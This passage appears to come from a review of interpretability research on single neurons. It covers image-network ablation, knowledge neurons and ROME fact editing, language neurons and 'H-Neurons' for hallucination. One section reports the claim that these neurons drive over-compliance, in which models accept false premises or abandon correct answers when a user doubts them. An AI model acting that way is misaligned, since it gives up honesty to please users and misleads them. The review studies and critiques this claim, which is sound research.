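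The two sets of results are compatible. The 2018 reply confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but contradicted the broader suggestion that selective units are therefore not worth studying. Morcos and colleagues had warned that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. The bed unit illustrates the difference, because "bed" is a feature that helps the network recognise several of the 365 classes but is not itself a class.

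### Hits and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, asked whether "detector" was the right word. Most of them were psychologists, and they used measures from signal detection, which assesses how well someone can tell a signal from noise. A good butterfly detector should respond to most butterflies (a high hit rate) and to few other things (a low false-alarm rate). They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, an image network from 2012, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and examined over 5,000 units.

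No unit in the tested layers came close to being a grandmother cell. One unit looked like an excellent detector of monarch butterflies, with a selectivity of 0.92 and monarchs in 59 of the 60 images that activated it most. But a threshold that admitted only those 60 images would catch just 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all.

Lowering the threshold includes more monarchs but also more other images. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the hit rate minus the share of other images above the threshold, which gave 0.82 for this unit. They report that over 99% of the images above this threshold were not monarchs. That makes the unit sound worse than it is, because fewer than 1 in 500 of the images were monarchs. Even if a unit responded to every monarch and only 10% of other images, 98% of its responses would be to other images.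 The monarch unit's false-alarm rate was at most 18% by the usual definition, which is the share of other images that the unit responds to.

They also tested 49 units in three networks that Network Dissection had classified as bus detectors, using 100,000 photographs, 300 of them labelled as buses. At most 58 of the 100 photographs that a unit responded to most strongly showed buses, and for some units none did. One of the better units responded to 99% of buses but also to 49% of other images, although its average response to buses was ten times as strong. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been street scenes with a bus in them, since ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, but these could hardly account for a rate of 49%.

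These results contradict the claim that the units detect objects in the ordinary sense. They clearly support the weaker claim that the units respond more to some objects than to others, since the best bus unit's 58% is nearly 200 times the chance rate. Gale and colleagues accept that the monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere, and consider the ablation results consistent with this.

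### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can show that a finished network depends on a unit. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training. Because the selectivity formula is differentiable, they could add it to the quantity that training minimises:

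$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\times\text{average selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes selectivity down and a positive one pushes it up. They trained 20 networks from different seeds at each setting.

| Network and data | Change in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
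| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1% |

Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, and the strongest push cut ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity, and found that this maximum generally fell too. It barely changed in the last two convolutional layers, however, so those layers may have kept some of their selectivity in combinations of units.

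Networks can therefore classify images well with very little class selectivity in their units. This contradicts the idea that selective units are necessary, but ordinary networks may still use the ones they have. The bed unit, for example, matters in the network that learned it, and Leavitt and Morcos did not penalise selectivity for features such as beds. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that selective neurons turned out to damage performance. That claim is stronger than these results support, because reducing selectivity improved accuracy in only one of the three networks. They also cite evidence that such neurons are left over from early training.

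### The microprocessor test

All these studies are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for an image network or a brain. Other researchers had scanned a dead salmon, which has no brain activity, to show that careless statistics can produce false signs of it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. They simulated the chip and treated the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as its behaviours.

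They removed each of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors, one at a time. Nearly half of the removals had no effect on any game, and about as many stopped all three games from running. A smaller number stopped only one game. No transistor is specific to a game, since each performs a tiny step in general operations such as adding numbers, but a researcher might have mistaken one from this last group for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Some transistors' activity also varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though their function wasn't directly related to brightness.

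Jonas and Kording anticipate the obvious objection that a brain is not a microprocessor. Brains are noisy, highly parallel and shaped by learning, and they usually keep working after losing a neuron. Methods that fail on a chip may work better on brains, and perhaps on image networks, where removing any one unit rarely affects overall accuracy much. Another objection is that the games were poor experiments. Comparing a program that only added numbers with one that only copied them would have made the removals much more informative. If so, ablation can still be a useful tool, but its results depend heavily on which behaviours a researcher thinks to test.

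The images that activate the bed unit contain beds, and removing the unit most impairs the network's recognition of rooms with beds, so two separate measurements agree. The Donkey Kong transistor would fail this check, because nothing in its activity would have pointed to *Donkey Kong* in advance. But neither measurement of the bed unit explains how the network recognises a bed from pixels, or how it combines "bed" with other evidence to decide on "youth hostel". Jonas and Kording's methods also left the equivalent steps in the chip unexplained.

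## Neurons said to store facts

Some researchers have claimed that a few neurons in a language model store a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and that changing those neurons changes the model's answer. Two papers made the idea popular. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues traced each fact to about four neurons, mostly in the top layers of a model called BERT. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues traced facts to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and rewrote them there.

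Both groups looked in the *feed-forward layers* (also called MLP layers), which alternate with attention layers and process each token on its own. A feed-forward layer computes an activation for each of its neurons, often several thousand, then multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds up the results. This resembles a lookup table in which each neuron activates on a pattern (the key) and contributes a vector (the value), and the dispute is about whether the table's entries are facts.

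### Finding and testing knowledge neurons

BERT is a 2018 language model that learned by filling in blanks in text, so Dai and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They used 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as "capital of", with about nine wordings of each fact. For each fact they then:

1. scored BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons on every wording;
2. kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth as high as the top neuron for that wording;
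3. discarded any neuron that didn't pass in most of the wordings, because a neuron for grammar or for a particular word should come and go with the wording, while a neuron for the fact should not.

The score comes from an attribution method called *integrated gradients*. Let $\bar w$ be the neuron's normal activation on a prompt, and let $P(x)$ be the probability BERT gives to the right answer when the researcher holds the neuron at $x$. Then

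$$\text{score}=\bar w\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar w)\,d\alpha$$

The researcher raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps (20 in this case) and adds up how much each step changes the probability of "Dublin".

At first, a neuron had to pass in 70% of the wordings. The researchers then adjusted this cutoff until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. The final average of 4.13 therefore results from the procedure and doesn't show how many neurons a fact needs. For comparison, they ran the same steps using each neuron's activation as its score.

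| | Knowledge neurons | Most active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability after zeroing them | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change after doubling them | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The zeroing result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had already picked neurons whose removal hurt the answer. For a single neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar w)-P(0)$, which is exactly how much the probability drops when that neuron is set to zero. The percentages are also relative, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.43 counts as about 28%, and BERT might still answer correctly.

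The low overlap between facts is better evidence. Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences from the web. The average activation was 0.485 on text that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on text that contained the subject but not necessarily the answer, with random words blanked out. But a neuron that responds whenever a city name belongs in the blank could produce much of this difference without storing anything about Ireland.

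Finally, they tried to rewrite facts by changing the output vectors of these neurons. The new answer became BERT's top choice in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they changed random neurons instead. They presented this as a proof of concept.

### Tracing facts to the middle layers

Meng and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that predicts the next token instead of filling in blanks. They used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that adds random noise to the subject of a sentence instead of swapping in another subject. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, adding noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" made "Seattle" less likely. They then restored one value saved from a run without noise and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

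Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's representation of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers look up the fact as the model finishes reading the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies it to the end of the prompt.

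Dai and colleagues found BERT's knowledge neurons in the top layers, which seems to contradict this. But they scored neurons only at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, so they couldn't have found any at the subject.

Meng and colleagues then tested their account by editing. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the output vectors of one feed-forward layer as a matrix $W$ that turns keys into values. The key $k$ is the list of neuron activations at the end of "The Space Needle". The researcher searches for a value $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix so that $k$ produces $v$:

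$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top},\qquad \hat Wk=v$$

Here $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between $v$ and the old output. $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it keeps changes to other entries small.

They tried this on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they had built. After the edit, the model rated the new answer above the old one for 100.0% of the prompts, up from 22.2%, and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the model rated the right answer higher in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1%. When they edited knowledge neurons instead, the model rated the new answer higher for only 28.7% of the prompts.

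### Which measurements reproduced

Causal tracing has reproduced well. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports the same average pattern in Gemma-2-2B. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. All four models showed the early-to-middle feed-forward site at the end of the subject, though it was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. An attribution method and an ablation test identified the same site.

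These are averages, and individual facts vary a lot. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Many had their strongest effects outside layers 4–9, the range in which ROME and its successor MEMIT can successfully edit facts.

The search for knowledge neurons also replicates on BERT. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, again found neurons for factual relations in the top layers. The search has transferred poorly to other models. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, applied the BERT method and two newer ones to GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. For each fact, they pooled the neurons found for any wording and calculated the share found for more than one wording. They called a fact inconsistent if this share fell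 below a cutoff.

All three methods classified 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. Setting the cutoff differently gave 53%, 70% and 70%, so the exact figures depend on the cutoff, but many facts are inconsistent either way. Even among the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3-8b, fewer than a fifth of the neurons were identified for more than one wording.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports the opposite of the original result. In the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, eight neurons each ranked among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of 20 prompts about different facts, so it is hard to see how each could store a single fact. Zeroing the top 20 neurons for a prompt raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. This is a small test on one layer of one model, and Balogh leaves the BERT result open. The rise is also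 odd, since zeroing a single neuron with a high positive score should lower the probability. It may come from removing 20 neurons at once, or from a difference in how the scores were ranked.

### Whether the neurons store knowledge

If the search finds only stored facts, it should find little when there is no fact involved. Niu and colleagues therefore tested the search on grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses". In BERT, it found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every plural pair.

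Zeroing the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to predict "both" and "several", which the search had never used, so the neuron is related to plurals. But it also made BERT less likely to predict "scattered", which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. This suggests that the neuron tracks words that tend to occur together. The effect was also weak, since zeroing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word.

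Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The evidence shows that the search isn't specific to facts, since it finds the same sort of neurons in the same layers for grammar. But whether a pattern linking "Ireland", "capital" and "Dublin" counts as knowledge depends partly on the definition.

Redundancy can hide the effect of any ablation, so it may also explain why zeroing a few neurons changes so few answers. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, searched multilingual versions of BERT and GPT for *degenerate knowledge neurons*, which are sets of neurons that can stand in for one another. Zeroing one neuron of a pair barely changes the answer's probability, but zeroing both lowers it sharply. The researchers tested only pairs because the number of possible sets doubles with every neuron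 added.

This defence is reasonable, but it makes the original claim harder to test, because a researcher would have to find the backups and remove them too.

Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger revision called *query localization*. In this view, neurons correspond to a particular wording of a question, and attention selects which neurons to use. When they erased the neurons found for one wording in LLaMA3-8b, the effect on other wordings scored 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

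Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested whether different sets of whole layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B could retrieve the same fact. They gave a model the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and passed its representation of Merkel through only a few layers. The layers in between received values from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", processing Merkel didn't require those layers. Most facts required more than one layer, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one alternative set of layers that also worked.

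*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) argues that only brittle knowledge, such as a fact the model gets right in one language and wrong in another, can be isolated to a few components. If so, a well-known fact like Ireland's capital is unlikely to have its own neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem, that many neurons linked to hallucination have close substitutes.

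### Whether locating a fact helps to change it

The first two papers treated successful edits as evidence that they had found where facts are stored. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption by editing each of their 652 facts with ROME at nine layers of GPT-J and comparing the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, and facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should be more successful at layers with larger tracing effects.

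Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Knowing which layer had been edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One weakness of this test is that ROME moved the new answer's probability over 96% of the way to its maximum at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, another model, another dataset and other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer when the subject was noisy, as it is in tracing. Across all these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

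The result doesn't make tracing wrong, because tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a normal run, while editing shows where a change can override the answer. ROME searches for whatever value produces the new answer, so it can succeed at a layer that never held the original fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by interrupting a necessary step in the computation, wherever the knowledge is stored. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average.

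Successful editing is therefore weak evidence of where a fact was stored, and tracing is a poor way to choose a layer to edit. Park and Jo chose their layers by measuring directly how well edits worked. *Circuit-Diff* used tracing, but also compared edits at eight candidate ranges of layers.

Editing knowledge neurons never became reliable. In an evaluation by Yao and colleagues that Niu and colleagues cite, it succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Researchers still use the method for finding these neurons. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find neurons related to knowledge about social bias, then strengthens them to make a model less biased.

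ROME is much better at changing the answer to a chosen prompt, but the model's answers to related prompts often don't change to match. For example, an edit that changes which university someone attended should also change the model's answer about the city where they studied. Yao and colleagues found that editing methods generalised to paraphrases about 90% of the time and to such consequences about 50%. Niu and colleagues changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, and the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". When they made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

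In their larger tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, ROME succeeded on over 96% of direct prompts but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. Meng and colleagues had already warned that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so the poor results on reversed statements confirm a known limit. The synonym failures are more damaging, because prompts using "toothache" and "tooth pain" test the same fact in the same direction.

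## Neurons said to carry languages, truth and hallucination

The original claim was that each knowledge neuron helps store one fact. Since 2024, many papers have made similar claims about much broader traits. They report that a small share of a language model's neurons, often 1% or less, accounts for its ability to use French or its tendency to make things up. Researchers have also reported neurons tied to refusing requests.

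Most of these papers follow the same recipe:

1. Run the model on two or more sets of text that differ in the trait, such as French and English, or correct and incorrect answers.
2. Rank the neurons by how differently they behave on each set.
3. Alter the top-ranked neurons, for example by setting them to zero or multiplying their activations, and see whether the trait changes.
4. Alter the same number of random neurons for comparison.

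The sets of text nearly always differ in more than the trait. Chinese and French differ in script as well as grammar, and the questions a model gets wrong tend to be about more obscure subjects than the questions it gets right. The ranking is also misleading if researchers test neurons on the same examples they used to pick them. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. If their activations were independent noise, about four would still perfectly separate ten correct answers from ten incorrect ones.

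Comparing with random neurons can also be too weak a test. If the chosen neurons are mostly in one layer and the random ones come from all layers, the layer may explain the difference in effect. Chosen neurons are also often unusually active, so setting them to zero is a bigger change than doing the same to typical neurons.

### An entropy score for languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, searched for language neurons in LLaMA-2, BLOOM and other models. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through a model. For each neuron, they recorded the share of tokens in language $k$ on which its activation was above zero. They then rescaled these shares to add up to 1, giving $p'_k$, and computed the entropy:

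$$-\sum_k p'_k\log p'_k$$

A neuron that activates in only one of the seven languages scores 0, and one that activates equally often in all seven scores about 1.95. Tang and colleagues discarded neurons that were rarely active in any language and kept the lowest-scoring 1%, which was about 23,000 neurons in the version of LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights.

The cutoff therefore determines the number of language neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses the same score with cutoffs from 1% to 5%. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that neurons shared by several languages can also score low enough to qualify. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same.

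Tang and colleagues set each language's neurons to zero, asked the model open-ended questions, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. These are some of the ratings for the largest LLaMA-2:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
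| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The chosen neurons clearly matter more than the random ones. But zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62 points and the Spanish score by only 1.50, so it is hard to call these neurons specific to Spanish. The effects on prediction error looked more selective, although removing French neurons still raised the error on Spanish.

The random comparison is also weak. About 7,000 of the 23,000 language neurons were in the model's second layer, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. Tang and colleagues say only that the comparison neurons were randomly selected. If they were drawn evenly from the model's 80 layers, about 290 would be in the second layer, and the random test would leave that layer almost untouched. Some of the damage could therefore come from disrupting an early layer, regardless of which neurons are chosen there. This can't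 explain why disrupting the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese most, but it makes the gap between chosen and random neurons hard to interpret.

With its Chinese neurons set to zero, the model answered a question written in simplified Chinese with a mixture of traditional characters and English. It could evidently still process the question, so the neurons may have more to do with producing simplified characters than with processing Chinese in general. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the same entropy score, states this script-based explanation in its title.

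### Turning the neurons up

If these neurons carry a language, raising their activations should make a model more likely to answer in it. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations to their usual level for the language of the question, the share of answers in that language increased from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 87% to 99% for Chinese.

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, tried this with 18 languages and six models, none of which Tang and colleagues had used. To measure steering, they gave the three smaller models incomplete statements of fact in one language and counted how often the intervention made the answer in another language more likely relative to the answer in the original one. The best settings succeeded over 90% of the time on average. This test is easy to pass because any shift in the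 right direction counts, even if the model would still answer in the original language. An intervention that pushed the model at random would score around 50%.

Setting neurons to zero can be a misleading way to "switch them off". When Rahmanisa and colleagues set the English neurons to zero on Indonesian prompts, the models moved *towards* English in 84% to 100% of cases, probably because these neurons have values slightly below zero on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero raises them. When the researchers instead set each neuron to a low value from its own range, the figure fell to between 5% and 34%.

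Steering did little to improve the models' abilities. Raising the activation of a language's own neurons changed average accuracy on three sets of knowledge and reasoning questions by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. Raising another language's neurons usually reduced accuracy, by up to 7 points. Mondal and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that language neurons didn't help models transfer skills between languages. The neurons can influence which language a model writes in, but little evidence suggests they contain its competence in that language. Rahmanisa and colleagues compared the language neurons with neurons that were active in every sentence of a language, which is a useful contrast but not a random control.

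### Random neurons moved by the same amount

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), from September, includes a much better control. The study replaces the entropy score with one that uses the whole range of a neuron's activations. For languages $k$ and $k'$, it measures the overlap between the two distributions of activation values $v$:

$$\int \min\big(p^k(v),\,p^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

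The result is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The researchers picked neurons for which the distributions for one language, or a small group of languages, overlapped little with those for the rest. To test a language's neurons, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages.

The method picks neurons whose activations differ most between languages, so setting them to the other languages' average changes their activations a lot. Changing any neurons that much might do as much damage. To test this, the researchers drew random neurons from outside the selected sets, with the same number in each layer, and shifted each one by the same number of standard deviations, in the same direction, as the language neuron it was matched to.

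In Llama-3.1-8B, altering the language neurons raised the loss on the target language by 1.198 on average, making perplexity about 3.3 times as high. Altering the random neurons raised it by 0.013, or about 1% in perplexity. Altering the random neurons raised the loss on other languages just as much, whereas altering the language neurons raised it by only 0.006. Results were similar in a second model, SmolLM3-3B (1.395 against 0.010).

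This rules out layer and displacement as explanations for most of the effect. The match isn't perfect, because two neurons moved by the same number of standard deviations can change their layer's output by different amounts, but that is unlikely to explain a ninetyfold difference. Chinese was the exception, with a rise in loss of only 0.009. The method found just 27 neurons for Chinese alone and assigned most of the others to a group shared with Japanese. Altering that group raised the loss on Chinese by 1.24.

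The control supports only the new study's neurons, but the study also tested the method of Tang and colleagues directly. Setting the neurons that method identified to zero in Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss by 1.724 for Japanese, 0.121 for French and 0.004 for English. In Qwen3-4B, the increase for French was 1.458, about twelve times as large as in Llama. The older finding therefore replicates in newer models, but very unevenly.

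The results for English also depend heavily on the choice of ablation. The new method found 188 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing their activations with the average from other languages raised the loss on English by 1.466, while setting them to zero raised it by only 0.011. These neurons already average close to zero on English text and are much more active in the other languages. They might be better described as "not English" neurons, because turning them on makes the model act as if it were reading another language.

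### Hundreds of neurons, none in charge

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues took a different approach to language in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of six words in each of nine languages, for a total of 54 prompts. They used an attribution method to estimate how much each neuron contributed to each answer, then looked for neurons whose contributions distinguished one language from the others.

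They found hundreds of such neurons, but none that controlled the output language on its own. Their method can find single neurons with large effects. In a task about US state capitals, changing one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions. The language result is compatible with that of Tang and colleagues, who altered thousands of neurons at a time.

With only six prompts per language, a neuron that responds to particular wording can easily look like one that responds to the language. One neuron in the first layer separated German prompts from the rest perfectly, but according to its automatic description, it activates on "Ant". This is presumably the start of *Antwort*, German for "answer", in which case the neuron detects part of the prompt template. Arora and colleagues suggest that many of the neurons may have narrow functions, such as producing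 one part of speech in one language.

### Neurons that predict false answers

In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues made a similar claim in *H-Neurons* about hallucination, which is when a model gives a plausible but false answer. They studied six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. They asked each model every trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever saying it didn't know.

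For each neuron $j$, they measured the size of its contribution $h^{(j)}$ to its layer's output $h$:

$$\frac{\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

They averaged this over the tokens of the answer itself and trained a classifier to recognise false answers. A penalty in the classifier set most neurons' weights to zero, and they called the neurons with positive weights *H-Neurons*. These made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons.

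On new trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on equal numbers of random neurons. They also did better than random neurons on biomedical questions and questions from web searches. But on questions about things that don't exist, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1%, below both the random neurons and a coin toss. This result contradicts the statement in the paper's text that the classifiers did better than random neurons in every setting.

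Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, and abandon a correct answer when a user doubted it. They concluded that the neurons drive "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth. In their main experiments, they used random neurons as a baseline for the classifiers but not for the interventions, so it is unclear how much of the change is specific to H-Neurons. They also chose the penalty's strength partly by how well a model answered trivia questions with the H-Neurons suppressed, and one of the later tests reuses questions from the same collection.

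### The retest

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues, none of whom wrote the original paper, retested the claim on Gemma 3 4B, one of the original six models, and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They report that detection replicated and exceeded the original on two of three datasets, but that comparison uses different measures. The original figures are differences in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. The new figures are how far AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random false answer above a random correct one, exceeds the chance level of 0.5.

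A fairer comparison uses accuracy for classifiers trained on general trivia in Gemma 3 4B:

| Test questions | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| Web searches | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| Biomedical | 71.0% | 78.1% |

This is still a successful replication, particularly since the new classifier used only nine neurons and the original about 35. One difference in the data is that Cavus and colleagues counted "I don't know" as an incorrect answer, so their classifiers may partly have detected a model declining to guess.

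The selection of particular neurons was less stable. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues found across three datasets in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier hadn't picked. When neurons are this similar, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others more or less arbitrarily. When the researchers resampled the training data five times, the neurons shared by any two of the resulting sets made up, on average, between 45% and 69% of all the distinct neurons in the two sets. With a different penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the neurons originally picked still ranked at the top.

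The sets for biomedical and web questions had no neurons in common, so no neuron appeared in the sets for all three datasets. Yet a classifier trained on either of those two datasets did better than chance at ranking answers from the other. The information about false answers seems to be spread over many neurons, so that a classifier can detect it from different small samples of them.

The causal evidence is weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Setting the H-Neurons to zero in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, but setting random neurons in the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%, more than half as large a drop. In MedGemma, zeroing the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while zeroing random neurons raised it by 1.8. The significance tests compared suppression with no intervention, so they don't show an effect beyond that of random neurons. The researchers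 also didn't measure over-compliance, which the original causal claim was about.

### Truth or familiarity

A classifier for false answers can also identify "truth" neurons, since a neuron with a negative weight counts as evidence that an answer is correct. Gao and colleagues altered only neurons with positive weights. Cavus and colleagues selected every neuron with a non-zero weight, so their suppression test may have switched off "truth" neurons as well, which could help explain why accuracy fell.

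The text of *H-Neurons* labels false answers 1, while the formula beside it labels correct answers 1. This is probably a slip, but a team that coded the method from the formula would find neurons linked to correct answers instead of false ones.

More seriously, neither team separated truth from familiarity. Questions that a model always gets right are likely to be about better-known people and places than those it always gets wrong, so a neuron that responds to obscure names could look like a hallucination neuron. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question would help distinguish the two kinds of neuron. Both teams had such answers but excluded them from training by dropping every question with mixed results.

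### Results of the retests

| Claim | Original evidence | Later test | Tester's independence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons supports each language | Tang and colleagues: zeroing them damaged answers in that language | Rahmanisa and colleagues raised their activations in 18 languages | No shared authors | Steering worked for most languages; abilities improved little |
| Same claim | Same evidence | *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* zeroed them in newer models | Korean-funded team with a rival method | Large effect for Japanese, almost none for English, varied by model for French |
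| Same claim | Same evidence | Arora and colleagues traced neurons behind 54 prompts | No shared authors; not designed as a retest | Hundreds of language-related neurons, none in sole control |
| Neurons with distinct activation ranges support each language | *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*: altering them raised the loss | Random neurons matched for layer and displacement | Same team | Passed, with little effect for Chinese alone |
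| H-Neurons predict false answers | Gao and colleagues: classifiers in six models | Cavus and colleagues trained new classifiers in two models | No shared authors | Replicated |
| Hallucination can be traced to those specific neurons | Gao and colleagues: a sparse classifier picked them | Cavus and colleagues resampled the data and changed the penalty | No shared authors | Not supported; many substitutes |
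| H-Neurons cause over-compliance | Gao and colleagues: scaling them changed behaviour | Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy instead | No shared authors | Still untested; small effects on accuracy, not clearly beyond random neurons |

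## Whether neuron labels hold, and whether the same neurons recur in retrained models

The studies of languages and hallucination started with a trait and searched for related neurons. Researchers also start with a neuron, collect the text that activates it most, and look for a common theme. This is quick and often gives a convincing label, but the label may depend on which text they searched.

### One neuron, three meanings

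*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher using only one of these datasets would probably have given the neuron a confident but wrong label.

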